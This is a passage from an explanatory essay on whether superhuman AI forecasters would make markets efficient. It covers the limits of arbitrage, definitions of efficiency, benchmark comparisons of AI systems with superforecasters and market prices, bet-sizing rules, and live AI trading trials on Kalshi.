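# Would superhuman AI forecasters make markets efficient? Better forecasts and the limits to arbitrage

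## What would it mean for AI forecasters to make a market efficient?

Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information about what is traded there, and they have long argued about how close real markets come to this. Some AI systems now research questions about the future and estimate the probability of each answer. If such a system (an *AI forecaster*) became better at this than any person or market, people would trade on its forecasts, which would correct some wrong prices. But other wrong prices have lasted for weeks or months even though traders knew they were wrong, and it isn't obvious how a better forecast would help correct those.

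A *prediction market* is an exchange for contracts on whether a stated event will happen. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known ones. A contract might pay $1 if a certain country has joined the European Union by the end of 2029, and nothing if it hasn't. If it trades at 40 cents, a buyer breaks even on average when the event has a 40% chance of happening, so the price implies a probability of 40%, ignoring interest for now. If the best forecast anyone can make by any method is 50%, the contract is worth 50 cents, ten cents more than its price. That gap is a *mispricing*, and trading against it is what professionals loosely call *arbitrage*.

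### From the forecast to the price

The forecast has no effect on the price until somebody trades on it, and there are several places to get stuck on the way.

The trader needs an account on the exchange, which the law in their country or a rule at their employer may forbid. They also need money, because the buyer on a prediction market normally pays in full. When a trade creates a new contract, one person puts up 40 cents for the YES side and another puts up 60 cents for the NO side, which pays $1 if the country has *not* joined. To make sure the winner gets paid, the exchange holds the dollar as *collateral* until *resolution*, the official decision on whether the event happened. So a trader with $4,000 can buy at most 10,000 contracts, and the $4,000 is stuck until the end of 2029 unless somebody buys the contracts sooner at a decent price.

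A trader also needs someone to trade with. Exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of how many contracts people have offered to buy or sell and at what price. Imagine that the book for the EU contract holds offers to sell 200 contracts at 40 cents, 300 at 43 and 500 at 47, and nothing else below 50. A trader who buys all 1,000 pays $444 for contracts worth $500. The expected profit is $56 before fees and interest, compared with $100 if all the contracts were on sale at 40 cents. The cheapest remaining offer is now 50 cents, so buying has brought the price into line with the forecast. But if people who are certain that the country will never join keep posting offers at 40, the trader has to keep buying to hold the price at 50, and $4,000 may not be enough. A market's *depth* is the amount traders can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount.

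Borrowing matters less on prediction markets than elsewhere because someone who thinks 40 cents is too high for the EU contract can buy NO at 60 cents. A share has no NO side, so a trader who thinks it overpriced has to *sell short*: borrow the share from an owner for a fee, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. Sometimes no owner will lend, and if the price rises, there is no limit to how much the trader can lose. *Margin* is the deposit that lets a trader hold a position bigger than their own money would buy. The broker or exchange checks the position against current prices, and when losses eat into the deposit, it makes a *margin call*. The trader then has to add money or have the position closed at the current price.

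*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, lists four obstacles that stop professionals from correcting prices: risk, the cost of short selling, limits on borrowing and margin, and limits on the trader's own capital. Only risk has much to do with forecasting, and a forecaster can't remove all of it.

### Three things "efficient" can mean

People who argue about whether AI will make markets efficient often have different outcomes in mind.

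The least demanding meaning of efficiency is that related prices are consistent. Under the *law of one price*, claims with identical payoffs should cost the same. Suppose YES costs 40 cents on one exchange and NO on the same event costs 55 cents on another. A trader can spot this mispricing without forecasting the event, buy both for 95 cents, and collect a dollar whatever happens, as long as both exchanges resolve the question the same way.

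Yet such gaps can be enormous. Gromb and Vayanos describe the case of 3Com, an American technology company that sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public on March 2, 2000. 3Com announced that later in the year its shareholders would receive 1.525 Palm shares for every 3Com share they owned, so a 3Com share had to be worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion, and the mispricing lasted about two months. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but Palm shares were hard to borrow. Traders could already find the mispricing with simple arithmetic, so an AI forecaster would have given them no new information.

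Prices can also agree with each other and all be wrong. With YES at 40 cents and NO at 60, the EU contract obeys the law of one price exactly, and each side is ten cents off. So a more ambitious standard is that prices should match the best available forecast. It comes from the Chicago economist Eugene Fama. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. For a contract that pays $1, again ignoring interest and any reward for risk, this comes to

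$$p = P(\text{event} \mid \Phi)$$

where $p$ is the price and $\Phi$ stands for the information. Fama distinguished three forms by what goes into $\Phi$. In the weak form it holds only past prices, so nobody can profit from studying the price chart. The semi-strong form adds everything public, such as earnings announcements. The strong form adds what only a few people know, a company's managers for instance.

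On Fama's 1970 account, a market can be efficient even if investors disagree about what the evidence means, as long as none of them can consistently make better evaluations of it than those implied by market prices. A person trading on a superhuman AI forecaster could do so. If 40% was the best forecast any human could make, then 40 cents was an efficient price. Once an AI system can work out from the same public documents that the chance is 50%, the market becomes inefficient, even though the price hasn't moved. Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger made explicit in 2004 that efficiency depends on the forecasting methods available. According to *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (Frahm 2013), they define a market as efficient relative to the information, search technologies and forecasting models that people have at the time, and better AI changes the last two.

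It does much less for the strong form. A system that has read every public filing still hasn't heard what two ministers agreed over dinner. (It might even make prices worse in this respect: in a model by Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, traders with better analysis of public records rely less on their private clues, and so less of that private knowledge reaches the price.)

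Most people in finance would defend the standard that no trader can profit after costs. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the 1970 review, Fama (1991) conceded that the extreme version of market efficiency is "surely false" because information and trading cost money. Fama thought a weaker version, which he credited to Michael Jensen, was more sensible. Under Jensen's 1978 definition, which Frahm (2013) quotes in full in *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis*, a market is efficient with respect to some information if nobody can make economic profits by trading on it, meaning profits after all costs and an adjustment for risk.

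The EU contract can pass Jensen's test and fail Fama's. Suppose the exchange charges a fee of two cents per contract and pays no interest on collateral, and the trader could earn 6% a year elsewhere. Buying at 40 then costs 42 cents, which would grow to 50 cents elsewhere in the three years before the contract resolves. The expected payout is also 50 cents, so the trade makes no economic profit, even before compensating the trader for an even chance of losing the stake. Nobody has a reason to buy, so the price stays at 40, and anyone who reads it as a probability gets 40% instead of 50%. This calculation doesn't include the cost of making the forecast, so a free AI forecaster wouldn't change the result. If the same contract resolved next month, however, 42 cents would buy an expected payout of 50, a 19% return in a few weeks, and it's hard to believe that the offer at 40 would last the day.

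Jensen's "adjustment for risk" makes efficiency hard to test. To show that a share price is wrong, one needs a model of how much extra return investors want for bearing that share's risk, and when the price and the model disagree, the model may be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem, and expects that it will always prevent precise measurements of how efficient the stock market is. Prediction markets mostly avoid the problem because their contracts settle on observable outcomes, such as whether the country joins. This is one reason they are useful for studying how AI forecasters would affect efficiency. If hundreds of unrelated short-dated contracts trade at 40 cents and half of them pay out, the prices were too low, and errors in a model of risk can explain little of the gap.

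### Textbook arbitrage and the real kind

In textbooks, arbitrage means buying something in one market and simultaneously selling the same thing for more in another. The trade needs no capital, carries no risk and pays its profit up front. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued that almost no professional arbitrage works this way, and illustrated this with a trade about as close to the textbook case as real ones get.

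Their example has two futures contracts (agreements to deliver something on a later date at a price the parties settle now), each for German government bonds with a face value of DM250,000. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. Shleifer and Vishny suppose that the two are otherwise identical, which wasn't quite true of the real ones. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as good-faith money. If both prices then go to DM242,500, each exchange pays over DM2,500 and the arbitrageur closes the position. But the Frankfurt price might go to DM250,000 first, while London stays where it was. Now the Frankfurt exchange wants another DM5,000. The gap has doubled, so the trade is more attractive than ever, and an arbitrageur who can't find DM5,000 has to get out at a loss. (Things get worse, in the model that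 follows, when the money belongs to clients who see only the loss.)

Even *riskless* arbitrage, where the final payoff is certain, can require more capital before then. Buying the EU contract is *risky* arbitrage, because the trader can only forecast its payoff. A trader whose 50% forecast is exactly right still loses the whole stake half the time.

The usual answer to that is to make many bets. Suppose a trader buys a hundred unrelated contracts at 40 cents each, when each is worth 50 cents. They cost $40, pay out $50 on average, and lose money only about 2% of the time. An AI forecaster might matter here, since it can research a hundred questions about as easily as one, and few human experts can. But the risk is this low only if the contracts are unrelated. A hundred contracts that all depend on the same election, or that the forecaster could misjudge for the same reason, are closer to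 one large bet.

Shleifer and Vishny also consider a market in which a very large number of small traders each take a tiny position against every mispricing. None of them would run short of capital or worry much about risk, and together they would correct prices. Shleifer and Vishny reject this as a picture of the real world because they think millions of small traders lack the necessary knowledge, and the few specialists who have it need other people's money. This objection was reasonable in 1997, but it might no longer hold if a cheap superhuman forecaster gave small traders that knowledge. They would still face fees, legal barriers and the three-year wait.

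### Friedman's argument

An old argument suggests that informed traders will win in the end, whatever obstacles they face on a given day. Milton Friedman made it in 1953 as part of his case for floating exchange rates. In a passage quoted in the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010), he observes that speculators can destabilize a price only if, on average, they sell when it is low and buy when it is high, which loses them money. Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* paraphrases the rest of the argument, which is that speculators who keep losing money have to find another job, and those who remain buy low and sell high, pulling prices toward value.

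Every time somebody sells the EU contract at 40 cents when it is worth 50, the buyer gains ten cents on average. After enough of these trades, the seller is broke and the buyer has more money to bet with. A better forecaster should speed up this transfer of money, since it wins more per trade. Timmermann and Granger made the related point that forecasters change prices when they trade on what they find, so a predictable pattern will "self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors" (*Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, 2002, the discussion-paper version of their 2004 article).

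Economists have found flaws in Friedman's version. In Ljungqvist's model in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones when shocks to money supply growth persist. When the shocks are temporary, speculators stabilize the rate, as Friedman said. This worry seems to me too narrow for the question about AI, because a volatile price can still be accurate.

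The bigger problem is that losing traders don't always leave. *Noise traders*, who trade for reasons other than a good forecast, may be hedging, having fun or following a rule. Many top up their accounts from a salary or are replaced by newcomers, and some are forced to trade. Gromb and Vayanos describe a study by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford of mutual funds that had to sell shares quickly because clients were withdrawing money. The shares under the heaviest forced selling fell 7.9%, relative to what one would otherwise expect, over the quarter of the sales and the one before. They regained 6.1% over the following year and 9.7% over eighteen months. The funds would have had to sell even if they had forecast the recovery perfectly, and a buyer needed spare cash and had to be able to wait a year or more.

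## Do AI systems forecast better than market prices do?

Most tests of AI forecasters compare them with people, but a trader has to beat the market price. On the EU contract, that price is 40 cents, which already combines the opinions of everybody who has bet on the question. If the market is as good as the best human forecasters, an AI system could match them and still give a trader no reason to buy. As of December 2026, the best AI systems roughly match the best people, but there is much less evidence that they beat prices.

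Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. A price gets a score in the same way. If $p$ is the price and $q$ is the best available forecast, the price's score on such contracts averages

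$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is luck, which nobody can remove with the information they have. The second is the error from mispricing. On the EU contract, with a price of 0.40 and a best forecast of 0.50, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.01, so the price scores 0.26 and the best forecast would score 0.25. A ten-cent mispricing is valuable to a trader, but it changes the score by only 4%. This is why it takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly better one.

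### Matching the best people

A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are *market questions*, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

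The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the leading system came from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. FRI calculated how likely luck alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one it saw if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference real, so FRI could not tell these systems apart from superforecasters. That doesn't prove they are equal, but FRI says its results fit parity better than an AI lead. Cassi's was the first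 named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied that the human forecasts in this comparison were two years old. According to its *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although the company's own research had found that teams do better than individuals. AI developers have kept improving their systems since then. The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum user, counted 57 resolved market questions for the humans, all from one round, and up to 3,076 for an AI entry, all from other rounds. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty but concedes that the comparison gets less reliable with time. It promised a new superforecaster round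 for fall 2026 but doesn't seem to have published one by early December. When the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, the evidence from ForecastBench was still the July post.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots answer the same questions in the same months in its FutureEval tournaments. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On December 1, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pros had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 0.26 is tiny, like giving the right answer 50.1% when the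 other team gives it 50%. Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind the Pros, which is like giving 41% to the right answer when the Pros give it 50%. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. But only a few bots are this good. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros.

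Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

### Copying the price

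We can learn little about markets from these results, partly because a forecaster can get a good score by repeating the price. If nine out of ten contracts priced at 90 cents pay out, a model that answers 90% to all ten without reading the questions gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The first model looks like a skilled forecaster, but nobody can make money from its forecasts because they never differ from the price.

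Copying market prices is a practical problem on ForecastBench, since FRI gives forecasters the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw prices too. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier FRI analysis, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had seen. The company also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one of its forecasts.

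Dominus calculated how much of a ForecastBench score copying the market price can explain. The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. FRI runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median score is 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would score 70.93, so the models' changes to the price made it less accurate on balance. The superforecasters score about 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

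Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) did significantly better, but Dominus estimates that luck would produce about two such results.

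Dominus argues that these two still deserve the easier test because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It's much less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi's system in July for ranking so high on market questions, and Dominus tested it in August on largely the same outcomes.

Dominus describes the 442 entries in the headline result as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. An entry that copied the older price exactly could therefore fail the test. In a simpler count against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have. The newer price is the right comparison for a trader, who can't buy at an old price.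 But a trader can also look up the newer price before forecasting, and some of these systems may not have done so.

Of the four platforms that supply the "market" forecasts in these results, only Polymarket lets people trade for real money and so profit from a better forecast. Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus and RAND combine people's forecasts without any trading. Beating these three crowds is probably easier than beating people who lose money when they are wrong.

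### A worse forecaster can still improve the price

Alur, Stadie and others at the hedge fund Bridgewater tested a forecasting system on busier markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes the system, in which ten AI agents research a question independently. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction pushes the forecast away from 50%, because language models hedge too much. On ForecastBench the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

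The harder test used 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from a popular prediction market, excluding contracts that had traded fewer than 5,000 times. The system, which matched superforecasters on another set of questions, scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111.

Alur and colleagues then found that the weighted average of the two forecasts that would have scored best put about two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the system. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. Suppose the EU contract trades at 40 cents and such a system forecasts 70%. The combined forecast is about 50%, which makes the contract about ten cents too cheap. A trader who relied on the system alone would think it was thirty cents too cheap and bet far too much.

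This result matters more for efficiency than the system's failure to beat the price, because a forecaster can improve the market without beating it if it has information that the price doesn't reflect. The Brier score squares errors, so the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 corresponds to a typical gap of about seven cents between the price and the combined forecast, which is a lot on a contract that pays a dollar.

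The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 separate markets would be. The markets had already resolved, so the system had to search for news as of each earlier date, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. In a live test, where this can't happen, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had resolved and the difference could easily be luck. The system ran on OpenAI's o3, which is now an old model, and researchers have since compared three frontier models directly with Kalshi and Polymarket prices.

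People can sometimes beat real-money prices as well. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment scored its superforecasters' and Polymarket's election-eve forecasts for 16 races. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Alaska was still too close to call, but the superforecasters stayed ahead under either result. Their lead was clearest in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they had given the winning Democrats better chances than the market did. A single good judgment about the national mood could explain their lead in all three states.

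### How much room is left?

If prices are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, a superhuman forecaster will find little to correct. In the formula, nearly all of the price's error would be the luck term, $q(1-q)$.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a view like this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think geopolitical forecasting has a high *irreducible error*, or error from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already near the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform such people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. The Metaculus results fit this prediction so far. They would also fit if AI systems were just passing the human level as they continue to improve, and the bots did close a 20-point gap in about a year.

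The Bridgewater result is better evidence, and it suggests that *prices* are not at the limit. If a price already reflected everything anyone could know, averaging it with a less accurate forecast couldn't improve it. Some errors also look too regular to be chance. Alexander writes that top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier this summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, in 2026, and AI has since solved one. Forecasters who keep missing in the same direction can do better by adjusting the other way. But AI forecasters made the same mistake as humans, which is awkward for the optimists.

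A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The sports model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The film model predicted box office takings from the number of screens and Google search traffic. Markets beat these models by 3% for sports and 6% for films in *root mean squared error* (the square root of the average squared error). If crowds with money at stake can barely beat a formula with two inputs, maybe there isn't much more to know, which would leave little room for better forecasts.

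Alexander objects that sports are a strange place to look, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 in Brier score by Alexander's calculation, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. Goel and co-authors had anticipated the objection and repeated the comparison for American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets' advantage was still small. But these games are between professional teams under the same salary cap, so they are weak evidence about forecasting wars or elections.

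A more basic problem is that the argument compares the market with the formula but compares neither with the limit on forecast accuracy, and both may be missing the same information. Percentage differences in root mean squared error are also misleading for traders, because a small difference can reflect a large mispricing. The ten-cent mispricing in the EU contract raises this error from 0.50 to 0.51, or 2%. On contracts like that one, a forecaster with an error 3% below the market's would be finding mispricings of about 12 cents.

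Market prices can match how often events happen overall even when the individual prices are wrong. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowds' forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas. With such a match, about 40% of the contracts priced at 40 cents pay out. But if half of those contracts were really worth 20 cents and the other half 60, about 40% would still pay out, and every price would be wrong by 20 cents.

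Alexander has tried to estimate how much room for improvement remains, using a scale on which professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Each estimate assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by an amount similar to some past advance. If the gain matched the markets' advantage over the simple models of 2010, the AI would score 56. If it matched the lead that Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, has over ordinary superforecasters, the AI would score 65. The highest estimate, 85, comes from chess, where the best programs can give top humans a head start of more than two pawns and still win. Alexander then imagines a market at 50% on an event that will happen. Under the three estimates, the AI would on average give the event 54%, 56% and 62% respectively.

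Alexander admits that these are guesses, with some rough arithmetic that relied on AI. Samotsvety's score comes from its own track record page. The chess comparison seems the weakest, because chess involves no luck and the dispute is about how much of forecasting is luck.

But a move from 50% to 54% implies that prices were wrong by more than four cents, because it is an average over only the events that happen. Suppose 200 contracts trade at 50 cents, and an AI forecaster correctly gives half of them a 64% chance and the other half 36%. Of the events that happen, 64 come from the first group and 36 from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is only 54%, even though every price was wrong by 14 cents. By the same arithmetic, Alexander's 62% would mean a typical mispricing of about 24 cents. Even the lowest estimate is twice the seven-cent gap in Bridgewater's data, although that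 data also includes contracts near zero or a dollar, where prices have less room to be wrong.

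## Does a better forecast turn into trading profit?

Some AI systems forecast more accurately than the market price and still lose money trading, while some forecasters could profit even with forecasts less accurate than the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) explain both results in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* with a formula that splits a trader's expected profit into three parts.

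### Where the profit comes from

As before, $p$ is the price of a contract and $q$ is the best available forecast. Call the trader's own forecast $f$. Under the simplest betting rule that Gu and colleagues study, the trader buys $2(f-p)$ contracts, so the bet is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. (If the number is negative, the trader buys NO instead.) Each contract earns $q-p$ on average, so the bet earns $2(f-p)(q-p)$ if the trader can buy everything at the price $p$. Rearranging this, and subtracting a loss $L$ for price impact, gives

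$$\text{expected profit} = \underbrace{(p-q)^2-(f-q)^2}_{\text{score gap}} + \underbrace{(f-p)^2}_{\text{divergence}} - L$$

The *score gap* is the price's average Brier score minus that of the trader's forecast, so it is positive when the forecast is more accurate. The *divergence* is the squared distance between the forecast and the price. $L$ is the extra money the trader pays because their own buying uses up the cheapest offers.

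Suppose a trader knows that the EU contract is worth 50 cents while it trades at 40. The score gap and the divergence are both 0.01, so a bet of 0.2 contracts earns two cents. A bet 5,000 times as large, or 1,000 contracts, earns $50 from the score gap and $50 from the divergence. In the order book from the first section, $L$ is $44, which leaves the same $56 profit as before.

Disagreeing with the market makes money only if the trader tends to be on the right side. If the price is already right at 40 cents and a trader forecasts 70%, the divergence of 0.09 and the score gap of minus 0.09 cancel, so the trader makes nothing on average, even before costs.

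An inaccurate forecaster can still profit by betting on the right side. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a contract trades at 50 cents and is worth 60, and the trader forecasts 90%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, so the score gap is minus 0.08. Adding the divergence of 0.16 gives an average profit of eight cents on the trader's bet of 0.8 contracts.

On a single yes/no contract, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price can expect a profit before costs. Such a forecaster always buys when the contract is underpriced and sells when it is overpriced, so the expected profit is positive whatever the size of the bet. Across several contracts, a forecaster who is more accurate only on average can still expect a loss, because a large bet on the wrong contract can lose more than small bets on the others earn.

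### How an accurate forecaster can lose

The best-known rule for choosing bet sizes comes from John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A *Kelly* bettor picks the stake that would make their money grow fastest in the long run if their forecast were exactly right. When their forecast $f$ is above a contract's price $p$, they stake a fraction $(f-p)/(1-p)$ of their money. On the EU contract at 40 cents, they would stake a sixth of their money with a forecast of 50%, and half with a forecast of 70%.

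Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, and a trader forecasts a 70% chance of a payout when the real chance is 50%. Staking half their money is dangerous even though the contract is underpriced. A win turns $100 into $175 and a loss turns it into $50, so one win and one loss turn $100 into $87.50. The first bet makes $12.50 on average, but a trader who keeps staking half will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

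Kelly's rule can even lose money on average for a forecaster who is more accurate than the price. Gu and colleagues show this with an event that has three possible outcomes. Think of them as candidates in an election:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Real chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast and the prices are both far from the truth, but the forecast is slightly closer, with squared errors that add up to 0.92 compared with 0.98 for the prices. With several outcomes, a Kelly bettor splits each dollar in proportion to the forecast, so 64 cents go on A, 32 on B and 4 on C. That buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts, which on average pay out 72 cents, a loss of 28 cents per dollar.

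Under the proportional rule, the trader bets against 0.32 contracts on A, buys 0.44 on B and bets against 0.12 on C. This earns 22.4 cents on A, breaks even on B and loses 8.4 cents on C, for an average profit of 14 cents. Both traders mistakenly bet against C. The Kelly bettor loses more because Kelly's rule depends on the ratio of forecast to price, and 4 is 60% below 10, while 64 is only 20% below 80. The proportional rule depends on the difference, which is larger for A.

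Gu and colleagues derive a similar betting rule from every *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best by giving their honest probabilities. They prove that these are essentially the only betting rules that never lose on average when the forecaster scores better than the price, as long as the divergence covers the price impact. The proof concerns only expected profit, so a trader could still go broke along the way.

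### Ninety-four thousand forecasts

To test the rules, Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on events from Kalshi and Polymarket, counting each prompt version of a model separately. Their approach builds on Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) that collects new events every day and has models forecast them before they resolve. Gu and colleagues report that every agent on Prophet Arena's leaderboard had lost money, even though several forecast more accurately than the market.

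Five of the 18 beat the price. The average score gap was 0.0076 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the better of two prompts, 0.0039 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 0.0033 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 0.0003. But five of 18 would rarely be significantly above zero by luck, and this is better evidence that AI models can beat real-money prices than anything from ForecastBench.

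The returns depended heavily on the betting rule. These are percentages of the money spent:

| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to forecast minus price | +39 | +29 | +27 |
| Rule derived from the logarithmic score | +28 | +22 | +23 |
| Kelly's fraction, from a fixed budget | +15 | +12 | +11 |
| Same bet on every contract | +9 | +2 | +4 |
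| One bet per event, on the largest gap | +9 | −19 | −13 |
| Larger bets on smaller gaps | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Kelly, reinvesting all winnings | −100 | −100 | +1,247 |

The last row is not a fair test of Kelly's rule. For bets on NO, the formula in Gu and colleagues' appendix divides by the price of NO, whereas Kelly's rule divides by the price of YES. They also let the bettor borrow when the result is more than 100%. If YES trades at 98 cents and the forecast is 22%, their formula gives a stake of 38 times the trader's money. The correct Kelly stake is 78% of the trader's money, which is still very risky.

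Most of the profit came from divergence. Of Gemini's 39% return, 12 points came from the score gap and 27 from divergence. One version of GPT-5.5 returned 17% despite being slightly less accurate than the price. The other twelve models that were less accurate than the price returned between −7% and +7%.

This backtest, a simulation on past data, charges the quoted buying and selling prices but assumes that bets don't move those prices. That assumption matters most for the trades with the largest returns. In January 2026, a contract on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month had YES at 98 cents and NO at 5. Given that less than half an inch had fallen by January 23, an earlier Gemini model, Gemini 3, forecast a 22% chance of YES. The rain fell short, and the simulated bet on NO returned 1,900%. But the contract for more than three inches cost more than the one for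 two, even though any month with more than three inches also has more than two. This suggests that few people were watching these prices, so there may have been very little for sale at 5 cents.

### A $200 account

Gu and colleagues also ran a live trial, with real price impact and fees. They gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, using the proportional rule. Every two hours the model forecast contracts that would close within two weeks, and the program adjusted its positions. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24.2%.

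One of its trades shows what this kind of forecaster can add. A YES contract would pay out if the US president signed any executive orders between April 19 and 25. YES was trading at 66 cents, and news outlets were widely covering an order on mental illness treatments. But the president had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count. The model accounted for this publicly available date and cut its forecast to 31%. The agent bought NO at 37 cents, the president signed no executive orders that week, and the agent made $19.23.

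The trial shows that the rule can make a profit at real prices and after fees, at least for a very small trader. It gives little evidence of how much money an AI forecaster can make. Six trades produced most of the gain, which falls from 80% to 24% without them. Gu and colleagues put the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to its ups and downs, at 3.35, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.90 to 6.12, which runs from decent to extraordinary. A $200 account is also too small to show how trading $200,000 would affect prices. And the profit comes to about ten cents for each of the 1,605 forecasts, which may not cover the cost of running the model.

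One of the five authors, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi Research, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that good forecasts make money on its exchange. This doesn't affect the algebra, and the betting data are public, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the trial.

### Agents that lost money

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, ran a larger live test with much worse results. They gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models decided what to research, what to buy and how much, with a cap of 15% of the account per market. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. For the last four weeks they traded on Polymarket too, where they lost only 1.1% on average, against 22.6% on Kalshi. On Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. (One model's Polymarket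 result was 0% because it never traded.)

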